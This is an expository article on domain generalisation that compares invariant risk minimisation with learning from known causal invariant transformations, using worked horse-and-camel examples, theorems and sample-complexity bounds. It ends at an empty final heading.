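# Generalising to new domains with known transformations instead of recovered causal features

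## Why models fail in new domains and why causal features are hard to recover

Domain generalisation means training a machine-learning model on data from one or a few settings so that it also predicts well in settings absent from the training data. Each setting, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing, has its own distribution of inputs and labels and is called a domain (or "environment" in many papers). Models often fail in new domains because they rely on some part of the input that correlates with the label in the training domains but not elsewhere. One remedy is to find the causal feature, which is the part of the input that determines the label, and predict from that alone. Another is to train the model to ignore changes to the input that people already know are irrelevant to the label, such as mirroring a photograph or replacing its background. Much of the interest in the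 second remedy comes from the trouble researchers have had with the first.

### A classifier that relies on the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the common example of a network that learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses horses on grass and camels in the desert. A few invented numbers make the second version simple enough to work out by hand.

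An animal's shape S is horse or camel with equal chance. The label Y equals S with probability 0.8, so one label in five is wrong. The background B is grass or desert, and it "agrees" with the label when a horse label comes with grass or a camel label with desert. In the training domain B agrees with Y with probability 0.95, whatever the shape. (A photo studio could produce data like this if its logbook named the wrong animal one time in five and the staff hung the backdrop according to the logbook.)

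If a model receives both S and B, its choice of rule matters only when the two point to different labels. The background is right and the shape is wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all photographs, and the reverse is true in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. The background is therefore right in about 83% of conflicts, so the most accurate rule is to follow it always. That rule scores 95%, while a rule that uses shape alone scores 80%. In a new domain where B agrees with Y only 10% of the time, the background rule falls to 10% and the shape rule still scores 80%.

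Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. With enough data, ERM learns the background rule because that rule gives the lowest average loss. The background is a spurious feature, meaning a part of the input that predicts the label in some domains but does not determine it.

Preferring the shape rule requires a different standard, usually worst-case risk. Let Rᵉ(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f in domain e. The worst-case risk of f is the largest Rᵉ(f) over a stated set of domains. Suppose this set contains domains with every rate of agreement between B and Y, from 0 to 100%. The shape rule is wrong 20% of the time in every domain, while the background rule is always wrong in the domain where B never agrees with Y. No predictor can have a worst-case error rate below 20%, because in the domain where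 B agrees with Y 50% of the time, the background gives no information about Y and only shape helps predict it.

Worst-case performance is not always the right goal. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) argues that ERM is essentially the best one can do if new domains come from the same pool as the training domains, the goal is average performance and nothing else is known. He also argues that generalising to new domains is impossible without assumptions, since a test domain could be unrelated to anything in training.

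Two details of the example make ERM fail even with unlimited data. The first is that the labels are noisy. As Arjovsky points out for the cow pictures, if shape determined the label perfectly, ERM with unlimited data would choose shape, because a perfect predictor beats one that is 90% accurate. He adds that with limited data and a very large network, the background may still win. The second is that the background follows the label, not the animal. If the studio staff had chosen the background by looking at the animal, it would add no information about the label beyond what the shape already gives, and the best training predictor would be the shape rule. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) uses this distinction to sort the causal structures in this literature into easy ones, where ERM suffices, and hard ones, where a learner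 has to identify the stable features.

### The structural model, and what data can determine

Wang and colleagues write the general situation as

Y = m(g(X), η).

Here X is the whole input, g(X) is the causal feature, η is random noise and m is an unknown function that combines g(X) and η. The functions g and m and the distribution of η stay the same in every domain, while the distribution of X can be anything. The noise must be independent of g(X), but it may correlate with the rest of X. In the example, g(X) is the shape and η is the event that the label is wrong, which has a probability of 20%. Among inputs whose background conflicts with the shape, that probability is 83%. ERM exploits this correlation between the background and the noise, but its strength and direction depend on the domain.

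Knowing g would mostly solve the problem, but g is hard to identify. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it, at least up to harmless relabelling, such as whether g outputs 0 for horse and 1 for camel or the reverse. The training domain alone does not identify the causal feature, because the same data could be generated in reverse order. In that process, the background is first chosen as grass or desert with equal probability, the label then agrees with the background with probability 0.95, and the shape agrees with the label with probability 0.8. Every combination of shape, background and label has the same probability as before, so no amount of data from that domain can distinguish the two processes, although they differ on whether shape or background is the feature to trust.

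### Finding the causal feature by comparing domains

A second domain can help distinguish causes from other predictive features, because the relation between cause and label should stay the same while others shift. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this idea in a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. The method assumes that some subset of the input variables, together with noise, determines Y through the same function in every domain. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the subset and has the same distribution in every domain, so the distribution of Y given the subset is the same too. The method tests every possible subset for this invariance and returns only the variables that belong to all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a true condition at most 5% of the time, the returned variables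 are all true causes with probability at least 95%.

Suppose the method is applied to the horses and camels, with a second training domain where the background agrees with the label 85% of the time. Background alone fails the test because its agreement with the label changes from 95% to 85%. Shape and background together also fail. Shape alone passes because it agrees with the label 80% of the time in both domains. The empty set also passes, because half the labels are "horse" in each domain, so the method returns no features. For shape to be recovered, the mix of animals must also change. If 70% of the animals in the second domain are horses, 62% of the labels are "horse", so the empty set fails and only shape passes.

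The method is deliberately cautious, and with a single domain it never identifies any causes. Peters and colleagues prove that it recovers every cause in a linear Gaussian model if, for example, each variable other than Y has a domain in which an experimenter set only that variable, to a value different from its usual mean. They expect that fewer interventions will often be enough, and prove this for some causal graphs.

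Searching through the subsets of variables takes a lot of computation. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, so the authors suggest screening the variables first to reduce the number. Photographs pose a more basic problem because their variables are pixels, and "horse shape" is not a subset of the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues write that causation presumably happens between the things in front of the camera.

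Their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), therefore learns a representation Φ of the input in place of selecting variables. On top of Φ sits a classifier w, and the two solve this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being an optimal classifier on top of Φ in every training domain e.

If Φ keeps the background, the best classifier on top of it should be 95% confident in one domain and 85% in the other, so no single w is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only the shape, the same w is optimal in every domain. A constant Φ also satisfies the constraint, much as the empty set did above, but its loss is higher, so minimising the loss rules it out.

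That is an optimisation problem nested inside another, and hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The number w is now a dummy multiplier on the predictions. If scaling all the predictions up or down a little would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the penalty grows. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

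Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was 5 or above, with a quarter of the labels flipped. Colour matched the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training domains, but in only 10% of the test images. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, where the best possible accuracy without using colour is 75%. The comparison favours IRM somewhat, because they chose its settings partly by performance in the test domain and chose ERM's arbitrarily.

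### How the comparison breaks down

The original guarantee for IRM covers only linear models, and the number of domains it requires grows with the input dimension. The original paper looks for a nonlinear counterpart but does not prove one.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows exactly how many training domains IRM needs to recover the causal features in a simple classification model. For each label, the causal features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the same in every domain, and the d spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean changes between domains. The inputs are linear mixtures of the causal and spurious features, with unlimited data from each of E training domains. Apart from degenerate cases, the predictor that uses only the causal features is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if E is greater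 than d.

With too few training domains, a predictor can use spurious features and still meet IRM's constraint. Let μₑ be the centre of the spurious features in domain e and σₑ² their variance. Suppose a weighted sum of these features has weights p such that p·μₑ = c·σₑ² in every training domain, for one constant c. With E training domains and d spurious features, this gives E equations in d unknowns, which have a solution when E is at most d and the centres are linearly independent. The best coefficient on the weighted sum is then 2c in every training domain, so the sum meets the constraint. It also lowers the loss, because it adds information about the label. But the equation may not hold in a new domain. If backgrounds can vary in 100 independent ways, at least 101 training domains are needed to rule out such a sum. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that when E is at most d, a predictor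 built entirely from spurious features can satisfy the constraint, and that it beats the causal predictor in any training domain where the weighted sum is informative enough.

Their nonlinear result is more negative. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one inside balls around the training centres and matches the ERM solution everywhere else. Only a tiny fraction of the training data falls outside the balls, so it barely affects IRMv1's penalty, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as d grows. A new domain whose centre is far enough away (a distance of order √d) has nearly all its inputs outside the balls, where the predictor matches ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, the error rate is above 97.5%, less a small correction. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but leaves open whether training would find it. Even so, a low IRMv1 objective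 is poor evidence of invariance outside the training data. Training domains that covered the whole range of variation would fix this, but then ERM could be expected to do about as well.

One might hope that these failures need many dimensions. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, needed two bits. The label is +1 or −1. The first bit, which plays the part of shape, agrees with it 90% of the time in every domain. The second, the background, agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. They compared ERM, exact IRM and the linear form of IRM that IRMv1 approximates, using half the squared error as the loss:

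| Domain | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, background agrees 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, background agrees 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, background agrees 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM behaves as intended, but linear IRM relies on the background more than ERM does and performs worse in the test domain. This happens because the linear constraint only requires a single average to be zero in each domain, E[(φ(X) − Y)·φ(X)] = 0 for a predictor φ, and some predictors that use the background satisfy it in every domain of this family. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct domains already determine the full set of solutions, so adding more domains does not rule out these predictors.

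All three learned predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the problem affects their confidence but not their accuracy. Among predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, the equation has misleading solutions only when the label noise is below about 0.15, so there are none at the 0.2 noise level of the horse and camel example. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test domain, which is disappointing but better than the theory predicted.

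Exact IRM can also fail, by selecting the riskier of two invariant features. Kamath and colleagues built a family of domains with two features, each of which has the same relation to the label in every domain. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every domain. Predicting from the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training domains, the second feature has the lower training loss, so IRM selects it even though its worst-case loss across the family is higher.

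The same paper has a more encouraging theorem for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. If the domains vary analytically with some parameter (smoothly enough that behaviour on a small stretch determines behaviour everywhere), almost any two training domains are enough to determine which predictors exact IRM counts as invariant. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this, even with infinitely many training domains. But these results assume exact probabilities, which finite samples never match. In one of the paper's examples, shifting the agreement rates by half a percentage point or less left the constant zero as linear IRM's only solution.

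### Stating what does not matter

These methods all try to discover an unknown invariance from differences between domains. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that with only a few training domains, one cannot verify the conditions that guarantee such methods will work. They also list a different kind of sufficient condition, which is that the predictor is optimal on the training domains and stays optimal under every transformation of the input that preserves the causal feature.

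Knowledge of such transformations can come from outside the data. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast IRM with the older practice of building known invariances into a model through its architecture or through altered copies of the training examples. Wang and colleagues use this older approach and connect it to the structural model. Their method requires knowing changes T to the input that satisfy g(T(x)) = g(x), but it doesn't require knowing g. For example, most people would agree that pasting a camel onto a lawn doesn't change the camel's shape, though hardly anyone could write down the function from pixels to that shape.

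## Proofs that known transformations are enough

Wang and colleagues call a change T a causal invariant transformation if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every x. They prove three theorems about learning with such transformations. All three require data from only one training domain, whereas invariant risk minimisation can need a great many. But someone has to supply the transformations and be right that they leave g(x) unchanged.

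### Why the causal feature gives the best worst case

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner already has g and doesn't involve transformations. For each value w of the causal feature, let φ(w) be the prediction with the lowest expected loss on training inputs with g(X) = w. The theorem is that the predictor φ(g(x)) achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk over all domains that fit the structural model Y = m(g(X), η). In the horses and camels example, φ(g(x)) is the shape rule.

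To prove this, Wang and colleagues take any rival predictor h and any domain P, and construct another domain Q in which h does at least as badly as φ(g(x)) does in P. Q has the same input distribution as P, but its noise is independent of the whole input, whereas the noise in P only has to be independent of the causal feature. In the photo studio example, the staff would keep the photographs and rewrite the logbook, getting one entry in five wrong regardless of the backdrop. Q still fits the structural model, so it counts towards the worst case. The label in Q depends on the input only through g(X), so h cannot have a lower expected loss than φ(g(x)) there. And φ(g(x)) has the same expected loss in Q as in P, because that loss depends only on the causal feature and the noise, which are independent of each other in both domains. The worst-case loss of h is therefore at least as high as that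 of φ(g(x)).

In the studio's rewritten logbook, the background agrees with the label about 66% of the time. The background rule's accuracy therefore drops from 95% to about 66%, while the shape rule's accuracy stays at 80%.

This result assumes that the values of the causal feature found in the new domain also occur in training. A studio that photographed only horses would have no data for working out φ(camel). Wang and colleagues don't list this as a condition, because they treat two functions of the causal feature as the same if they differ only on values that have probability zero in training. Those values may be common in a new domain, though.

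### From the feature to its transformations

Theorem 2 removes the need for g. The predictor φ(g(x)) is also a solution of this problem:

minimise over h the largest value of E[L(h(T(X)), Y)] over all causal invariant transformations T.

Here L is the loss, and the expectation is over the single training domain. φ(g(x)) gives the same output before and after any such T, so its loss is the same for every T. To complete the proof, it is enough to find, for any other h, one T under which h's loss is no lower. Wang and colleagues choose one representative input for each value of the causal feature and let T send every input to its representative. In the example, T could put every animal on grass. Only the shape would then vary in the input, so h could not exceed 80% accuracy.

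Transforming one domain can also reverse a spurious correlation. Swapping grass and desert in every training photograph cuts the background's agreement with the label from 95% to 5%, so the background rule has a very high loss under that T and is not the minimiser.

Theorem 2 is hard to use as it stands. Nobody can list all the causal invariant transformations of a photograph (a complete list would amount to knowing g, up to relabelling), and even a modest list takes a lot of computation to search. Wang and colleagues give the example of rotations by 1, 2, ..., 360 degrees, which requires computing 360 losses. The theorem also guarantees only that φ(g(x)) is one of the solutions, and there can be others if, for example, two predictions tie for the lowest loss.

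They therefore define a causal essential set as a set of causal invariant transformations that one can chain to turn any input into any other with the same causal feature. Formally, whenever g(x₁) = g(x₂), there are finitely many transformations T₁, ..., T_K in the set such that T₁(T₂(...T_K(x₁))) = x₂. If whole-degree rotations are the only irrelevant changes, the one-degree rotation alone forms a causal essential set.

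Theorem 3 is that, for any causal essential set, the predictors of the form φ(g(x)) are exactly the solutions of this problem:

minimise E[L(h(X), Y)] over h, subject to h(T(x)) = h(x) for every input x and every T in the set.

The quantity to minimise is now the ordinary loss on the original training domain, spurious correlation and all. The constraint does the work.

The main step of the proof shows that if h is invariant, it is a function of g. If two inputs have the same causal feature, some chain of transformations leads from one to the other. The output of h stays the same at every step, so h gives both inputs the same output. The value of g(x) therefore determines h(x), which means that h(x) = v(g(x)) for some function v. The minimisation then splits into a separate problem for each value w of g(X). Among inputs with g(X) = w, h makes the single prediction v(w), and φ(w) is by definition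 the best single prediction. Since φ(g(x)) also meets the constraint, it is a solution.

The function v does not have to distinguish every value of g. If two breeds of horse have different shapes but the same label probabilities, the same prediction works for both. Vuong and colleagues likewise allow a representation to map an input to any causal factors that have the same label probabilities as the true ones.

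### One swap is enough for the horses and camels

The running example has four inputs, a horse or a camel on grass or desert. Let T swap the background but not the animal. T alone is an essential set because it turns a horse on grass into a horse on desert and vice versa, and does the same for camels.

Without a constraint, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules on four inputs. The constraint leaves four: always answer horse (50% training accuracy), always answer camel (50%), follow the shape (80%), or answer the opposite of the shape (20%). Minimising the training error now selects the shape rule, which scores 80% in every domain.

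Plain augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples with their old labels, has the same effect here. Suppose each photograph gets one copy with the background swapped. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, so it agrees in half of the doubled data. In that data, the label matches the shape 80% of the time within each combination of shape and background. ERM on the doubled data therefore learns the shape rule too.

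Adding swapped copies works because they are in balance with the originals. If fewer than one photograph in five gets a swapped copy, the background rule still has the lowest average error, so ERM still learns it. If the copies outnumber the originals by more than five to one, ERM learns the reversed background rule, in which grass means camel. The constraint h(T(x)) = h(x) doesn't depend on these proportions.

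When transformations are chained, small mistakes about T add up. Wang and colleagues offer rotation as a harmless change for handwritten digits, but Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* that some transformations can approximately turn a 6 into a 9. Rotating any digit by one degree looks harmless, yet 180 such rotations turn a 6 upside down. A predictor that is exactly invariant to a one-degree rotation must therefore give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label. So the condition g(T(x)) = g(x) has to hold exactly for every x, including inputs that have already been transformed many times.

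### An essential set for triangles of equal area

Wang and colleagues also give a less trivial example in which an essential set can be written down. The input is a pair of points in the plane, not on one line with the origin, and the causal feature is the area of the triangle that the two points form with the origin. They list five kinds of move that keep the area the same:

- rotate both points about the origin by up to 45 degrees
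- multiply the first point by a and the second by 1/a, for a between 2/3 and 3/2
- replace the first point by its opposite through the origin
- add the first point to the second, which slides the second point parallel to the base
- replace both points by their opposites.

They omit the short proof that these moves reach every triangle of equal area. The moves can bring any triangle of area A to a standard position, and reversing the moves that bring the target there then leads to the target.

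We first rotate, in several steps if necessary, until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis, then stretch repeatedly until it is at distance 1 from the origin. The base now has length 1, so the second point must be at height 2A or −2A. Next, we slide the second point sideways until it is directly above or below the origin. A single slide moves it by exactly one copy of the first point, which may be the wrong distance, but stretching by a, sliding and undoing the stretch moves it by a² copies. Flipping the first point before the slide and flipping it back afterwards reverses the direction of the slide. Finally, if the second point is below the axis, we flip the first point and then flip both, which returns the first point to where it was and moves the second above the axis.

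These moves can turn every triangle of area A into the standard one, and each move can be undone with others from the list. A predictor that is invariant to all five kinds of move is therefore a function of the area alone. This result depends on the angle and the stretch factor *a* varying over continuous ranges. In their simulation, Wang and colleagues use a fixed rotation of 15 degrees and a fixed stretch factor of 1.1, which are not enough to reach every triangle.

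### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Neural networks are hard to train under an exact constraint, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Let D be a measure of discrepancy between two outputs that is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise, such as squared distance. If the expected value of D(h(X), h(T(X))) is zero, then h(X) = h(T(X)) with probability one. Moving this quantity from the constraint to the objective gives

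minimise E[L(h(X), Y)] + λ · E[ largest D(h(X), h(T(X))) over T in the set ].

They call the resulting procedure RICE, for "regularized training with invariance on causal essential set". It first makes a copy of every training example under each transformation T. At each training step, it computes the ordinary loss on a batch of original examples, which is the only term that uses the labels. For each original, it also finds the copy on which the model's output differs most from its output on the original, and adds λ times that discrepancy to the loss. It then updates the model to reduce the total.

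With a finite λ the model is only partly invariant. Take the horses and camels, with squared error as the loss and squared distance as D. Without the penalty, the model gives a 99% probability that the label equals the shape when the background matches the shape, and 17% when it conflicts. With λ = 1 these probabilities become 83% and 71%, and both approach 80% as λ grows. When the background conflicts with the shape, the model starts to follow the shape at a λ of about 0.19.

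The penalty also checks less than Theorem 3 requires. The theorem needs h(T(x)) = h(x) for every x, because a chain may pass through inputs that never occur in the training domain. The penalty compares a training example only with its direct copies. If all the training photographs are upright and T is the one-degree rotation, the penalty compares upright photographs with those tilted by one degree, but never compares those tilted by one degree with those tilted by two. A guarantee for large rotations would need transformations that produce them in a single step, or a penalty on copies of copies. The background swap avoids this problem because one step covers the whole level set.

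Plain augmentation minimises the average loss over originals and copies. Worst-case augmentation, which corresponds to Theorem 2, uses the same copies but computes the average loss separately for each transformation and minimises the largest. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) shows that plain augmentation is enough if some available predictor makes no errors under any of the transformations. If no such predictor exists, one with a low average error can still have a high error under one transformation. Suppose one predictor has no errors under nine transformations and a 50% error rate under the tenth, while another has a 10% error rate under all ten. Plain augmentation selects the first because its average is 5%, although its worst-case error rate is five times that of the second. In the horse and camel example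 no rule is free of errors, but plain augmentation still works because the model can represent any rule and the copies are balanced.

In the general case, Montasser and colleagues minimise the worst-case error using only repeated ERM. All transformations start with equal weight. In each round, ERM finds a good predictor for the weighted mixture, and the procedure then raises the weight of the transformations on which that predictor did badly. After 8 ln k / ε² rounds for k transformations, a random choice among these predictors has a worst-case error within ε of the best possible, given enough data. For ten transformations and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,840 rounds of training, so the method is of more theoretical than practical interest for large networks. The method also needs a finite list of transformations. If every shift x + 1, x + 2 and so on were included, ERM on any finite number of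 them could return a rule that fails just beyond the largest.

Plain augmentation and a consistency penalty can differ in how many examples they need, even where both would lead to the same predictor with unlimited data. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove for linear regression that the penalty makes better use of limited data than ERM on the augmented data. The penalty also does better when they extend the comparison to augmentations that sometimes change the label.

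### A guarantee for each new domain

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) contains a related theorem with a stronger conclusion and stronger assumptions. In its model, two sets of hidden factors generate each input. The causal factors determine the label, apart from noise, and the non-causal factors cover everything else, such as background, pose and style. The factors produce the input and the label in the same way in every domain, but the joint distribution of the two sets of factors can change. Different values of the causal factors must almost always produce different inputs, so that the input reveals them.

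Suppose a predictor minimises the cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities) in the training domain and gives the same output for any two inputs with the same causal factors. Then, by the theorem, it also minimises the cross-entropy in any new domain whose causal factors all occur with positive probability in the training domain.

The proof resembles the last part of Theorem 3. Because of the invariance, the prediction depends only on the causal factors. The training loss is then a weighted average of terms, one for each value of those factors, and the terms are the same in every domain. Minimising the average minimises each term that has positive weight. A new domain changes the weights but not the terms, so the predictor is still optimal if every value with positive weight in the new domain also had positive weight in training. For example, if the training data contains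 only horses and camels, the proof covers a new mix of the two but not a domain that includes zebras.

The conclusion covers each new domain separately, whereas Theorem 1 covers only the worst one. This difference arises because the model assumes that label noise is independent of the background given the causal factors. The photo studio example violates that assumption. There, the predictor with the lowest training loss uses the background, so no predictor meets both conditions. The shape rule has the best worst-case performance in that example, but it is not the best rule in every domain.

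Even if the best training predictor already ignores the background, invariance fixes outputs that training leaves undetermined. If every horse in training stands on grass and every camel in the desert, shape and background predict the label equally well, and the training loss doesn't determine the output for a horse in the desert. Invariance requires that output to equal the one for a horse on grass. Salaudeen and Koyejo would class this as an easy structure for ERM, but it's easy only if the training data contain the relevant combinations of shape and background.

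The same paper derives a penalty from its theorem much as Wang and colleagues do, and compares several measures of discrepancy. The penalty can compare the two inputs' predicted probabilities, their class scores before conversion to probabilities, or their activations in the last hidden layer. All of these measures assume that the two inputs in a pair share the causal factors for every class. Pasting an animal onto a new background often breaks this assumption. If a photograph of a giraffe also has a zebra in the distance, the pasted copy keeps the causal factors for "giraffe" but loses those for "zebra", and a penalty on all classes would train the model to ignore the zebra. The proposed remedy, logit attribution matching, uses only the labelled class. Each activation in the last hidden layer contributes to that class's score, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between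 the two inputs' contributions.

### How many examples the guarantees need

The theorems above assume unlimited data. Montasser and colleagues ask how many examples a learner needs if it knows the set of transformations and chooses from a class H of yes-or-no predictors. Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case error on the training sample.

The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how rich a class of predictors is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some predictor in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules "positive if x is at least t" on the number line has VC dimension 1, because a suitable t gives a single point either label, but no t makes the smaller of two points positive and the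 larger negative. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) sets out the classical theorem that a class can be learned from examples under every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the class contains a perfect predictor, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε.

With transformations, the relevant class is H∘T, which contains every function of the form "apply some T, then apply some h from H". Montasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's worst-case error is within ε of the best in H once the number of examples m is of the order of

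m ≈ [ VC(H∘T) + log(1/δ) ] / ε².

Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples. The proof treats each combination of a transformation and a predictor as one function and applies the standard result that, with this many examples, the training error of every function in the class is close to its true error. The lowest worst-case error achievable on the sample is then close to the lowest achievable overall. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions greater than the number of training examples, so the bound is more useful for showing how transformations increase the number of examples needed than for predicting an error rate.

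Learning with k transformations requires few extra examples, because VC(H∘T) is at most of the order of VC(H) + log k. Going from 10 transformations to 100 only doubles log k. Montasser and colleagues contrast this with learning from k unrelated distributions, where the number of examples grows in proportion to k. They attribute the difference to knowing the transformations, which lets a learner generate all k versions of an example itself.

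Linear transformations don't increase the VC dimension if each predictor in H applies a linear map W to the input and then some function f, and H contains every choice of W. Applying a linear transformation T before W is the same as applying another linear map, W∘T, so "transform, then predict" is already in H and VC(H∘T) is no larger than VC(H). This holds even for infinitely many transformations. Mirroring a photograph, shifting it and blanking out fixed pixels are all linear in the pixel values, but replacing the background isn't, because which pixels to replace depends on where the animal is. The argument also doesn't cover convolutional networks, although Montasser and colleagues count them among the models that benefit, because it needs a first layer that can be any linear map and a convolution can't.

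In other cases the number of examples needed can be arbitrarily large. For every k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class H with VC dimension 1 and a set of transformations T for which VC(H∘T) is at least k, and any learner that must choose from H needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to VC(H∘T). They start with 3k points. For each group P of k points, a transformation T_P moves all 3k points to a region reserved for P, and a predictor h_P answers "negative" only on the new positions of the points in P. The data come from the 2k points outside P, all of them positive, so h_P makes no errors under any transformation. But the learner has to guess P, and after k examples, at least half of the points it has not seen lie outside P. If it guesses a group Q, then under T_Q its predictor wrongly answers "negative" on every point of Q that lies outside P, and the expected error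 is at least a quarter.

The construction is somewhat artificial, since a learner that always answered "positive" would make no errors. That rule isn't in H, and the lower bound covers only learners that must choose from H. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether other learners can do better in general.

### When some of the transformations may be wrong

Minimising the worst case is a poor strategy if the list contains a transformation that no predictor can handle. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three transformations. One predictor has an error rate of 1% under the first two and 49% under the third. Another has an error rate of 49% under all three. Their worst cases are equal, so the learner may return the second predictor, which is worse.

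They propose choosing the predictor whose training error is at most ε under as many transformations as possible. With enough data, if some predictor in H has an error of at most ε/3 under k transformations, the chosen predictor has a true error of at most 3ε under at least k. One can also give some transformations more weight than others. An alternative rule still minimises the worst case, but first subtracts from the error under each transformation the lowest error that any predictor in H achieves under it. In the example, the first predictor then scores zero under every transformation, and the rule chooses it.

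The counting rule needs a sensible ε, however. In the horse and camel example, the background rule has an error rate of 5% on the original photographs and 95% on the swapped ones, while the shape rule has 20% on both. With ε = 10%, the background rule succeeds once and the shape rule never does, so the learner prefers the background. With ε = 25%, the shape rule succeeds twice, so the learner prefers shape. A threshold below the label noise thus discards the transformation that would have corrected the model. In practice the noise level is often unknown, and the counting rule cannot distinguish an invalid transformation from a valid one on which a spurious feature fails.

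### What augmentation costs on the original data

Bouyahia and colleagues bound a different quantity for plain augmentation. They consider the gap between a model's expected loss on the original distribution and its average loss on the augmented training set. With m training examples and n random transformations of each, the size of the expected gap is at most

R · [ √(2 · shift) + √(2 · I₁ / m) + average of √(2 · I₂ / n) ].

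R is a constant that reflects the spread of the loss, and equals 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. The "shift" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the original distribution is from the augmented one. I₁ is the mutual information between the training set and the learned model, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. I₂ is the mutual information between the random transformations and the learned model, given an example. The average is over the training examples. If training uses the full set of transformations on every example, the last term disappears.

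More original examples shrink the bound's second term and more transformed copies shrink the third, but neither affects the first. Bouyahia and colleagues relate all three terms to what they call the group diameter, the largest average distance by which the transformations move any input. Stronger transformations make the model less dependent on individual examples but increase the shift. For example, when the learner estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution and the transformations add random noise, the first term grows without limit as the noise gets stronger, while the second goes to zero.

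For domain generalisation, the first term penalises a useful change. If the studio swaps the background of each photograph with probability one half, the shift is about 0.49, and the first term adds about 0.5 to the bound on the error rate, however many photographs there are. But the shape rule has an error rate of 20% on both the original and the augmented data, so its true gap is zero. The bound penalises breaking the link between background and label because a model that kept using the link would do better on the original distribution. Bouyahia and colleagues note that measuring performance on the augmented distribution instead makes the term vanish. This is closer to the aim of Wang and colleagues, though the augmented distribution is still one particular mixture of domains and not the worst of them.

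## What the proofs leave unidentified

Wang and colleagues write that their method avoids the identifiability problem because it never has to learn g. This is true of the training procedure, but their theorems also assume a set of causal invariant transformations, and a lemma in their appendix shows that the complete set carries the same information as g.

### A complete list of transformations determines the causal feature

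A level set is the set of all inputs that share one value of the causal feature, such as all photographs of horses. Two functions with the same level sets differ only in how they label them, so the level sets determine g up to relabelling.

By Lemma 1, one function, h₂, can be written as a function of another, h₁, if and only if every transformation that leaves h₁ unchanged also leaves h₂ unchanged. If exactly the same transformations leave both unchanged, each is a function of the other, so they are the same up to relabelling. The full set of causal invariant transformations therefore determines g up to relabelling.

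The proof is short. Suppose h₂ is not a function of h₁. Then some pair of inputs has the same value of h₁ but different values of h₂. Let T exchange these two inputs and leave all others alone. T preserves h₁ but not h₂, so the two functions don't have the same list of transformations. (The full list thus includes maps that nobody would think of as image edits, such as one that exchanges two particular photographs of horses.)

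The complete list of transformations determines the level sets, since two inputs share a level set exactly when some transformation in the list turns one into the other. A single well-chosen transformation would be enough. The proof of Theorem 2 uses a map that sends all inputs in a level set to the same representative of that set. Two inputs therefore have the same output exactly when they have the same causal feature, so the map is a version of g that labels each level set with a photograph.

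There are 256 ways to map the four inputs of the horse and camel example to one another, and 16 of them preserve the animal's shape. Four of these 16 send both horse photographs to the same horse and both camel photographs to the same camel. Each of these four is a shape detector, and they are easy to pick out because they have the fewest distinct outputs of the 16.

A causal essential set contains the same information in a shorter form. If the background swap alone is guaranteed to be an essential set, the four inputs form two level sets, one for each animal. Without that guarantee, we know only that inputs linked by a swap share a causal feature, and groups not linked by a swap might share one too.

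This knowledge cannot come from the training data. The photo studio's data could equally have come from a process in which the background is the causal feature, in which case the harmless change would be to replace the animal and keep the background. The background rule is more accurate in training than the shape rule, so a learner that chose its transformations by training accuracy would choose the wrong ones.

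### What the method does avoid

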